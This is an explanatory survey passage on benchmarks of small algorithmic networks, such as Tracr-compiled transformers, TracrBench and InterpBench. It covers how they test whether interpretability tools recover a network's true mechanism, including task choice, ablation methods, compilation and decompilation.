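# Benchmarks of algorithmic tasks for testing whether interpretability tools recover a network's true mechanism

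## What these benchmarks test and the terms they use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, step by step. Its tools take a network and one of the network's behaviors and return an explanation, which may be a list of the internal parts involved, a description of what each part does, or sometimes a short program. Benchmarks of algorithmic tasks test whether these explanations are correct. Each benchmark is a collection of small networks that do simple tasks such as sorting, counting or adding, and testers know the true mechanism of most of these networks before running the tool.

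Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary network. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps until the outputs are right. No person designs the calculation, so there is no known mechanism to compare a tool's explanation with. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways around this. Researchers can rely on qualitative evidence, such as a manual analysis of the same network, which takes a lot of work and may be wrong, or they can build a network to a known design.

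The field has not settled what a correct explanation would be. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that it has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different methods use incompatible metrics and that current practice rewards explanations more for being persuasive than for matching the network.

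A network's *mechanism* is the sequence of internal steps it uses to turn its input into its output. *Ground truth* is the mechanism that someone knows independently of the tool being tested, usually because they built the network to have it.

### Trying methods out on a machine that people understand

The idea comes from biology. In 2002 Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells his argument. In it, an engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist gets a hundred radios, cuts one transistor out of each and records what happens to the sound.

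A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked the question about a computer chip instead, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its overall logic down to its 3,510 transistors, and a simulator let them read or change any transistor's state. Jonas and Kording had the chip boot three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), treated the games like an animal's behaviours, and applied standard neuroscience methods.

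One of those methods is the lesion study, in which the experimenter destroys a part and watches what stops working. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Those 385 implement simple functions, such as adders, that the games happen to depend on differently, but a neuroscientist with data like these might well conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

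Recordings were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had no direct part in producing it. A technique that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals did better. It recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but still gave little insight into how the chip processes an instruction. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but gave much less understanding than electrical engineering students get from a course, and they urged scientists to validate methods on artificial systems with known ground truth.

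They acknowledge that a processor is not a brain, so the result does not show that the same methods fail on brains. They also suggest that the games were too complex for the lesion study, and that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step.

### Why the tasks are algorithmic

A network that only sorts or only counts comes close to that wish. Each input has exactly one correct output, so it is clear whether the network got it right. A person can write down a program for the task. The network can also be small enough for a researcher to intervene on every part in turn, which isn't feasible in a large language model.

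*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into network weights. It compares doing interpretability without known cases to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Networks made this way are simpler and tidier than trained ones, and a tool might exploit this, so the paper treats a pass as a minimum bar. A failure is not quite conclusive either, since some methods may rely on features that only naturally trained networks have.

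One of their programs, frac_prevs, has become a stock example. For each position in a string of tokens (the units of text that a network reads, here single letters), it gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The algorithm has two steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. At each position, average the marks from the start of the string up to and including that position.

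On the input x, a, c, x it runs as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Step 1: mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A network could also get the same answers by keeping two running totals, the number of x's and the number of tokens, and dividing the first by the second at each position. This procedure and averaging marks give the same outputs on every string, so no test on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. They are still different mechanisms, and a tool is wrong if it attributes the running totals to a network that averages marks.

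### The parts of a network

Most of the networks in these benchmarks are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer first turns the token at each position into a list of numbers. These lists form the *residual stream*, a shared memory. Every later part of the network reads from it and adds to it, and these parts are of two kinds.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it can read, all positive and summing to one, and then writes into the stream a weighted average of information from those positions. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it takes the numbers there, puts them through a non-linear function and adds the result back. A layer consists of several heads side by side, followed by an MLP, and a transformer is a stack of layers. In words, then:

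stream after a layer = stream before it + what the heads write + what the MLP writes

The stream at any depth is the sum of the original token lists and every contribution so far. A researcher can therefore remove or replace a single contribution and let the rest of the calculation continue.

The frac_prevs algorithm fits this design. An MLP can do step 1 because marking a token requires looking only at that token. A head can do step 2 by spreading its weights evenly over all positions so far, because the average of ones and zeros is the fraction of ones.

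Some benchmarks use an older design, the *recurrent neural network* or RNN, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, define it with two formulas:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input at step i, hᵢ is the memory, or hidden state, after that step, and yᵢ is the output. The function f updates the memory, and g computes the output from it. For frac_prevs, h would naturally hold the two running totals, f would increase them, and g would divide one by the other.

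### Circuits and ablation

Interpretability researchers usually describe a mechanism as a graph. The nodes are *components*, parts of the network that the researcher treats as single units, such as a head or an MLP. An *edge* carries the output of one component to another. A *circuit* is the subset of components and edges that carries out a given behaviour. In a transformer that solves frac_prevs as described above, the circuit consists of the marking MLP, the averaging head, the edge between them, and the edges linking them to the input and output. When a benchmark supplies a circuit for checking a tool's answer, that circuit is called the *reference circuit*.

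A much-studied circuit in a real language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

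To find out whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* it by replacing its output with something uninformative, then see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input, and the choice affects the result.

- Zero ablation sets all four marks to 0, and the network outputs 0 everywhere.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. If a quarter of the tokens there are "x", each mark becomes 1/4, and so does each output.
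- Resampling runs the network on a different string, say a, x, x, a, and copies over the marks from that run: 0, 1, 1, 0. The outputs become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

Replacing a component's output with zero is the crudest of these options. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network come to depend on the component's usual level of output, which may be far from zero. Replacing the output with its average keeps that usual level and removes only what varies from input to input.

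Resampling keeps the values realistic, but a single pair of inputs can completely hide a component's effect. In the example, the output at positions 2 and 4 is 1/2 both before and after the swap, although the MLP performs the same computation at all four positions. Researchers therefore average over many pairs.

Ablation is also the usual way to test a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its *faithfulness*, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's output. Redundancy complicates both uses of ablation. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name into the output only when the heads that normally do so are missing. Ablating one of the regular heads may therefore understate its usual contribution.

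### Interchange interventions

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. To test what it computes, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, running the network on one input while setting an internal value to what it would be on another. This is the same operation as resampling, and Gupta and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms, but in an interchange intervention the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the mechanism and uses it to predict the new output.

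Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. Run it on (1, 2, 3), and then run it again with the stored value taken from a run on (4, 5, 6):

(1 + 2) + 3 = 6
(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second run must output 12. If it holds only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it plays no part, the output will stay at 6. One match is weak evidence, so Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. Three single-digit numbers give a thousand possible inputs and so a million pairs, which is feasible to test on a tiny network.

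An easier method is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts the sum from the network's internal values. A probe's success shows only that the information is present in those values. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

### Three jobs for a tool

"Recovering the mechanism" can mean at least three things, and a tool may be good at one of them and useless at the others.

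The least demanding job is locating the circuit. The tool lists the components and edges that make up the circuit, and the benchmark compares this list with the reference circuit. For frac_prevs, a perfect answer would list one MLP, one attention head and their connections, without explaining what either component does.

Explaining a circuit starts once it has been located. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) separate the two tasks by providing the circuit and asking for the role of each component. In their frac_prevs transformer, the correct answer is that the first-layer MLP marks which tokens are "x" and a particular second-layer head aggregates those marks into a fraction. Khan and colleagues judge that automatic methods have made substantial progress on locating circuits, but that explaining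 them remains laborious and hard to standardise.

The third job is extracting the whole algorithm as a program that someone can read and run. A circuit may not provide such a program, even if every part is labeled. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that circuits are usually specific to inputs of a particular length and template, whereas an algorithm should cover strings of any length. Their method extracts programs from small trained transformers, and Michaud and colleagues' method, MIPS, turns trained RNNs into Python code.

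A program's correct answers don't show that it uses the same procedure as the network, though they are useful because anyone can run the program and count them. For frac_prevs, averaging the marks and keeping running totals would both get every answer right, whichever procedure the network uses. So would a program written from the task description by someone who had never examined the network.

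## Choosing the tasks

A program written from the task description alone may match the network's mechanism by luck. This is most likely when the description suggests only one method, so the choice of tasks affects what a benchmark can detect.

Many designers write their tasks in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program turns a sequence into another of the same length, working on all positions at once. It has five main operations:

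- Map applies a function to each element separately, such as doubling it.
- SequenceMap combines two sequences element by element, for instance by subtracting one from the other.
- Select compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "smaller than".
- SelectorWidth counts the marks for each position.
- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions.

Map and SequenceMap correspond to MLPs, and a Select followed by an Aggregate corresponds to an attention head. Familiar tasks can look odd in this language. For example, the sorting program in *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) counts how many other elements are smaller than each element and uses that count as the element's new position. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so numbering positions from zero gives the sorted list 10, 20, 30.

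### What to look for in a task

A good list of tasks covers a range of operations. Doubling every number takes a single MLP, whereas sorting also needs attention. If all the tasks were like doubling, a tool that works only on single MLPs would score well.

A tester who wants to check every input must keep both the input length and the vocabulary (the set of tokens that may appear) small, because ten possible tokens already give ten billion inputs of length ten. But short inputs can hide the difference between a general algorithm and a trick that works only up to a certain length. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and then tested them on lengths from 51 to 150.

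Whether an algorithm is correct can even depend on the vocabulary. Sun and Toneva use permutation detection, the task of deciding whether ten given numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. One of their procedures replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and then looks for repeats. This works if only the numbers 1 to 10 can appear, because ten different numbers must then include all of them. If 11 could appear too, the procedure would wrongly accept the list 2 to 11.

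The network must also be able to perform the task. A designer who writes the weights directly from a program needs only the program to exist, but one who trains the network also needs training to find a solution, which is harder to guarantee. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a theoretical result that transformers can learn C-RASP tasks in a way that carries over to longer inputs. C-RASP is a variant of RASP limited to counts and true-or-false values.

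Tasks with several natural algorithms are especially good for detecting when a tool's answer is only a guess from the task description. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for permutation detection, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates. If a designer builds equal numbers of networks from each, such a guess will be right about one time in six. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses a simpler case, hierarchical equality. Given four items, the network must output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. It could compute both equalities and compare them, or compute only the first and then get the answer in one step.

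Ordinary training also produces networks that solve the same task in different ways. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. One program relied on a per-position operation that encodes three-token combinations, and the other used only attention.

### TracrBench

Thurnherr and Scheurer wanted to make test networks easier to produce. Writing RASP programs for the Tracr compiler takes time and practice, so they tried having language models write them. The result, TracrBench, contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers.

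To choose the tasks, they asked language models for ideas, picked suitable ones by hand and added some from Michaud and colleagues' list. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 then attempted a program for each description. It got 49 right, and the researchers wrote the rest themselves. A generated program counted as correct only if it passed five steps:

1. The program compiles and runs without errors.
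2. Its outputs match those of a hand-written Python function on 1,000 test inputs, which are lists of one to ten elements.
3. Tracr's own validator accepts it. The validator filters out certain programs that Tracr would not convert into an equivalent transformer.
4. Tracr turns it into transformer weights without an error, such as a division by zero.
5. The finished transformer also gives the right outputs on the 1,000 inputs.

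Steps 2 and 5 are similar, but both are needed because a correct program can still produce a faulty transformer. Neither step examines the mechanism, which comes from the compiler, and both could miss a failure on rare inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 of the programs as prompt examples and tested whether language models could write the other 101. GPT-4-turbo, given all 20 examples and up to five attempts per task, wrote 57 (56%) correctly. Claude 3 Opus wrote 46% correctly. GPT-4-turbo wrote correct Python for 96% of the same tasks, so the difficulty was with RASP, which Thurnherr and Scheurer suspect is rare in training data.

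These results are dated, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with general-purpose models from 2025 or 2026. Newer work on generating such programs uses other methods. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) includes RASP in a test of recovering programs from records of their runs, with 32,000 training samples. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* presents the first automatic method for producing C-RASP programs from examples, and its tool takes at most 300 seconds to produce and verify each program.

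Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but advise against developing them on it, because the benchmark is small and its models' weights look very different from trained ones.

### Measuring difficulty

A benchmark with only easy tasks can't separate good tools from adequate ones, so designers want tasks that range in difficulty. Thurnherr and Scheurer measure difficulty by counting the RASP functions in each program. Most of their programs have 3 to 10, and a few have many more, up to 43. They prefer this to counting lines of code because some programs are mostly ordinary Python. In their program for marking prime numbers, most of the lines define a primality test, which the program then applies with a single Map.

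They also weighted each success by the number of functions in the program, so a solved program with 12 functions counted four times as much as one with 3. GPT-4-turbo solved 56% of the tasks but scored only 0.29 out of 1 on the weighted measure, because most of its successes were on short programs. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same pass rate, 46% and 45%, but Sonnet scored higher on the weighted measure, 0.27 against 0.23.

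One weakness of the count is that it can change with the program while the task stays the same. *The Shape of a Program* gives a rewriting rule that replaces the test "equal to c" with two tests, "at least c" and "at most c", and an operation that combines them. The outputs are identical, but one operation has become three. Another weakness is that Thurnherr and Scheurer checked their measure against how often a language model could write the program, which may not indicate how hard the finished network is to interpret. Marking primes is easy by their count, but the MLP that does it could be a lookup table, in which a tool would find no primality test.

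The network size a task requires is a less arbitrary measure. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a theorem for tasks that involve accepting or rejecting a string. A C-RASP program of depth k can define such a task if and only if a fixed-precision transformer of depth k can perform it. A program's depth is roughly the number of counting steps that build on one another. The smallest depth that works is a property of the task, so a clumsily written program doesn't change it. The paper also relates the number of variables in a program to the transformer's width, but this gives only an upper limit because a more efficient encoding might need less width.

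### How a task list can mislead

The most common problem is probably near-identical tasks. Suppose a benchmark has ten unrelated tasks and one delay task, in which the network outputs the number it saw one step earlier. Tool A handles delays well and most other tasks badly, while tool B is the opposite. The designer then adds nine more delay tasks, with delays of two to ten steps.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
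|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated tasks | 4 solved | 8 solved |
| One-step delay | solved | not solved |
| **Score on 11 tasks** | **5 of 11 (45%)** | **8 of 11 (73%)** |
| Nine more delays | 9 solved | 0 solved |
| **Score on 20 tasks** | **14 of 20 (70%)** | **8 of 20 (40%)** |

The ranking has reversed even though the tools are the same. Real task lists have the same problem. Twelve of Michaud and colleagues' 62 tasks belong to two families, delays and sums of the last few numbers, and MIPS solves all twelve. Counting each family as one task would lower its score from 32 of 62 (52%) to 22 of 52 (42%).

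Averaging within each family before averaging across families corrects the weighting, but someone still has to decide what a family is. Task descriptions are a poor guide, because sine, cube root and "is it prime?" sound unrelated, yet each is a single Map, which applies one function to each element separately. About 42 of TracrBench's 101 test tasks are of this kind. Gupta and colleagues reused 59 TracrBench tasks in InterpBench without explaining the selection, and about 40 of those are single Maps, so the share rose from roughly two fifths to two thirds. The 84 circuits in the benchmark that Khan and colleagues built on InterpBench average 1.94 components each, and 120 of the 163 components are MLPs. A good score on that benchmark is therefore fairly weak evidence that a tool can follow a computation through many parts.

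A designer can also make a task list too easy by dropping tasks that networks fail to learn. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which their RNN fell short of 100% accuracy. This was reasonable because they were testing whether a learned algorithm can be extracted, not whether RNNs can learn it, but the resulting score applies only to tasks the network has mastered.

Huang and colleagues kept such failures in their results. Eight of their algorithmic tasks produced transformers that also worked on longer inputs, and the method extracted a program from all eight. The transformers for the other three tasks did not work on longer inputs, and the method failed on all three. Without those three tasks, the score would have been 8 out of 8 instead of 8 out of 11. The researchers argue that the method should fail on these tasks because the networks probably contain no short program. That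 may well be right, but the networks still have mechanisms, and a user may want to understand a network precisely because it has learned something badly. The safest practice is to publish the discarded tasks and give the score with and without them.

Designers sometimes borrow existing tasks, which saves work and makes the choice depend less on their own taste. *MINAR* (2026) describes CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 tasks inspired by a standard algorithms textbook and meant for graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) takes ten well-known tasks with documented circuits, including classifying balanced brackets, and asks a language model agent to replicate the research.

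Famous tasks are risky when the interpretability tool uses a language model, because the published answer may be in the model's training data. Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two IOI tasks for this reason. They expect a varied set of small tasks to be safer. It probably is, but the source code for InterpBench's tasks is also public. Keeping some tasks unpublished would give better protection.

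### Many tasks or many sizes

A designer who can build sixty networks could cover sixty tasks at one network size or six tasks at ten sizes. Using more tasks would show which kinds of mechanism a tool can recover, while using more sizes would show how quickly the tool gets worse or slower as networks grow, which matters to anyone hoping to use it on a large model.

Growth can mean two things here. In a delay task, the problem itself grows: Michaud and colleagues found that recalling a number from k steps back took a memory of k + 1 numbers, since the network has to hold the current number and the k before it. The delay family that inflates a total therefore makes a good series of sizes. (AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks, also has task families.)

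The designer can instead keep the problem fixed and enlarge the network. Huang and colleagues did this for the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, using a one-layer transformer and a four-layer one. Translating the weights directly into code gave 56 lines for the first and 16,201,616 for the second. After pruning, both became equivalent three-line programs. On this task, at least, the extra layers did not prevent the method from recovering a short program.

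Sun and Toneva vary the algorithm as well. They built 100 networks for each of six procedures, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per network, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. A tester can use a set like this to check whether a tool's answer changes when the mechanism changes and stays the same when only the size does. Results for different sizes are better reported as a curve, or as the size at which the tool first fails. Adding them to a total of solved tasks would bring back the problem of near-identical tasks.

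## Compiling a known program into a transformer

A network is a good test case only if someone knows what it computes. The surest way to know is to write the program first and turn it into weights without training. A *compiler* does this for transformers, much as an ordinary compiler turns source code into processor instructions.

The best-known compiler is Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, which turns programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They could tell from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but they did not produce the weights.

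### How RASP works

The sequences in a RASP program come from *sequence operations*. The two built-in ones are *tokens*, which returns the input itself, and *indices*, which returns the positions, counted from zero. On "hello", *indices* gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations such as Map can change these values. For example, multiplying *indices* by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

Select records its marks in a grid, with a row for each element of one sequence (the queries) and a column for each element of another (the keys). With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "the key is smaller than the query", the grid is:

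| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Query 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Query 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aggregate then takes one average per row. For the values 10, 20, 30, the first row gives 10, the second gives (10 + 20)/2 = 15, and the third gives (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20. In a transformer, an attention head would compute the second row's average by putting half its attention on each of the first two positions.

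The frac_prevs program needs three lines. On the input x, a, c, x they give:

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | a 4-by-4 grid in which each row marks the positions so far |
| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

### From program to weights

Tracr turns such a program into a transformer in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph. For frac_prevs, an arrow runs from *tokens* to is_x, and further arrows run from is_x and *indices* to the final result.
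2. It lists every value that each operation could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. On strings of up to three tokens, for example, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on. The order is always correct, but the network is sometimes larger than necessary.
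5. It lays out the residual stream, giving each operation its own dimensions, which no other operation may use at any layer.
6. It merges blocks that sit side by side in a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

Each attention head in step 3 gives every position a score, and a function called softmax makes the position's weight proportional to *e* raised to that score, so no weight can be exactly zero. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplies all the scores by 100. An unselected position then gets e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one, which is practically nothing, and the selected positions share the attention equally.

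Attention weights must add up to one, so a row with no marks would still be a problem. Tracr therefore puts a special token at the start of every input. When a head needs a fallback, this token gets a score of 1/2 before the multiplication, so the head attends to it only if nothing else is selected.

The compiled frac_prevs network has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve of them encode the token, its position, and a constant 1 that later layers use. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

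| Layer | Role | Written at x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | Nothing |
| MLP 1 | Marks each "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | Averages the marks so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | None | Nothing |

The compiled model has two idle layers because Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. These idle layers help test interpretability tools, since a tool that assigns a role to either one is wrong.

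### A second example: sorting

The program sort_unique sorts a list of distinct numbers. Like the sorting program in TracrBench, it finds each number's place by counting how many others are smaller.

When the compiled transformer sorts the list 30, 10, 20, its first attention layer attends equally from the position of 30 to the start token and the two smaller numbers. The start token has value 1 and the numbers have value 0, so the layer outputs the average, 1/3. In general, it outputs 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of smaller elements. The first MLP recovers w by computing 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2, so 30 belongs at position 2, counting from zero. The second attention layer moves each number to its place, and the second MLP does nothing.

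Two equal numbers would get the same place. Lindner and colleagues break such ties in a longer program by adding to each number a small multiple of its position.

### The compression experiment

Giving every operation its own dimensions is wasteful, and trained networks don't do it. They often represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (*superposition*). Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions.

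They used a single matrix, W, to compress everything that a layer writes to the stream, and the same matrix transposed to expand it again whenever a layer reads. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, minimising the average over inputs of

loss = L_out + L_layer

L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

L_out measures how far the compressed network's final output is from the original's. In L_layer, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. L_layer is meant to preserve the original network's mechanism as well as its answers.

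Compressing the stream for frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 did not hurt the network's performance, but compressing it further did. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions. The input "x", the marks and the final fraction mostly kept separate dimensions, and the network dropped the information that distinguishes the letters a, b and c, which the task does not need. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not single out the features that mattered.

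The result for sort_unique was less reassuring, because the compressed network's layer outputs did not match the original's even though it sorted almost perfectly. Lindner and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs stayed at around 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

They traced the mismatch to the target position. The compiled network stores it as a *one-hot* code, with a separate dimension for each possible position. With four positions numbered from 0, position 2 is 0, 0, 1, 0. The compressed network used only one dimension, which suggests it stored the position as a single number.

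Nearly perfect outputs therefore did not guarantee that the compressed network kept the known mechanism, even though the loss penalised every departure from the original layers and only one matrix could change. The network still seems to compute a target position and move each number there, but it no longer uses a one-hot code, so a tool that reported one would match the compiler's description and be wrong about the network. Lindner and colleagues accept that this description is no longer an exact ground truth after compression.

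### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Without compression the notes are exact, but the network is unusually easy to interpret. Most of its weights are zero, and each feature lies along its own axis of the residual stream, so a person can read the variables directly from the activations. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes if a test needs to hide this. The network also lacks layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the stream before a layer processes it.

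RASP itself restricts what a compiled network can do. Its attention is all-or-nothing, whereas a trained head can attend to different positions by different amounts. Its programs also return definite values rather than the next-token probabilities that a language model returns. Tracr also prevents a program from combining two grids with "or". Adding the scores of two grids gives 2 where both mark a position and 1 where only one does, and multiplying by 100 then leaves the positions that scored 1 with almost no attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside some special cases, no other way of combining two grids over separate variables in a single head works either.

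Trained transformers often learn a different mechanism from the known program. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs, and the best ones reached between 96% and 100% accuracy. The attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, a histogram with a start token, and partially matched it on string reversal.

The program sort_unique finds each number's place by counting the smaller numbers, but trained transformers can sort very differently. Transformers with one layer fewer than Weiss and colleagues' program requires still sorted with 99% accuracy. They apparently counted how often each token appeared and produced the order from the counts, which works when the alphabet is small. The trained transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled writes the sorted list one number at a time, attending most at each step to the smallest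 number larger than the current one.

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled breadth-first search and the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm into graph neural networks, then compared these with networks trained on the same tasks. A trained network's accuracy was not strongly related to how closely its attention and intermediate values followed the algorithm.

These differences are why Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. They are also a reason to use semi-synthetic transformers, which get their weights from training but have a circuit that someone chose in advance.

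### Other compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that removes two of Tracr's limits. It allows loops by running the same layer repeatedly, and it replaces Tracr's large lookup tables with lists of rules. If an MLP must check whether ten letters spell one of 1,000 words, a table of every combination needs 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) entries, while a list needs 1,000 rules.

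This makes much more complicated programs possible. One of them solves SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP units, though it needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Another program adds whole numbers of any length, and the compiled version made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 50 digits.

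Shaw and colleagues also used ALTA to study how trained transformers compute parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. One of their programs goes through the string one position per layer and works at any length. Another counts all the ones in a single layer and then checks whether the total is odd. Transformers trained in the ordinary way behaved like the counting program, failing whenever a string had more ones than any string in training. Shaw and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of errors, which is weaker evidence than inspecting the weights would give. ALTA has no layer normalisation either, and they warn that its networks may not resemble trained ones.

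In 2026, language models began to do the job of a compiler. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeats an MIT experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes the weights of a small network in one reply, without running code. The model's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, against 517 in the original experiment. In the original network, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. The model seems to design a set of rules and translate them into weights. The evidence is that its networks averaged only 50% accuracy on handwritten digits, which have no obvious rules, while a simple comparison with average digits reached 82%.

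Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could give interpretability researchers more varied test cases than Tracr. However, a language model's description of its design could contain mistakes, so somebody would have to check it against the weights, whereas Tracr's description of a network is correct by construction. Language models are also not yet reliable at detailed work. *WeightBench* (2026) found that they could write working control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to make targeted repairs.

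### Training a network to reverse the compiler

A compiler can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed, which can be used to train a *decompiler*, a network that takes weights and returns the program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to recover the code. They tested it on 1,000 new programs.

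The decompiler reproduced 26% of the programs exactly. Of the programs it wrote, 91% compiled and 73% gave the same outputs as the original. When Thurnherr and Riesen had it predict each piece of code from the correct preceding code, exact matches rose to 30%, but only 41% of the programs gave the right outputs. They suggest that in this setting the decompiler had no access to its own earlier predictions and so could not adapt to them.

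The gap between 26% and 73% is hard to interpret. Some of the extra programs differ from the original only trivially, for example by taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. Two programs may also compile to the same weights, and then both are right. But other extra programs could describe a different mechanism. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had duplicate code.

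Thurnherr and Riesen doubt that their decompiler is ready for practical use. Trained weights look very different from the weights Tracr produces, and the decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

More recent methods work on trained networks. Huang and colleagues rewrite the weights directly as code and prune it, without a trained decompiler. They count a program as a success if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs. They tested the method on algorithmic tasks and on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It succeeded on 9 of the 14 languages where the network also handled longer strings, and on none of the 3 where the network did not.

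In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers (about 2,000 parameters each) from their weights. An early version reached only 45% accuracy when it had to simulate a whole MLP in one step. An MLP adds its result to its input, and a classifier given only the input could get 45.1%. The language model had learned this shortcut and was not really processing the MLP's weights. Accuracy rose to 99% when they split the calculation into steps and left the simple operations to ordinary code. Predicting a network's outputs is still less than recovering its algorithm.

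### Must a tool for trained networks also read compiled ones?

If compiled networks are simpler than trained ones, it seems that any tool that can interpret trained networks should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so a tool that fails on compiled networks can be ruled out. The strength of this argument depends on the tool.

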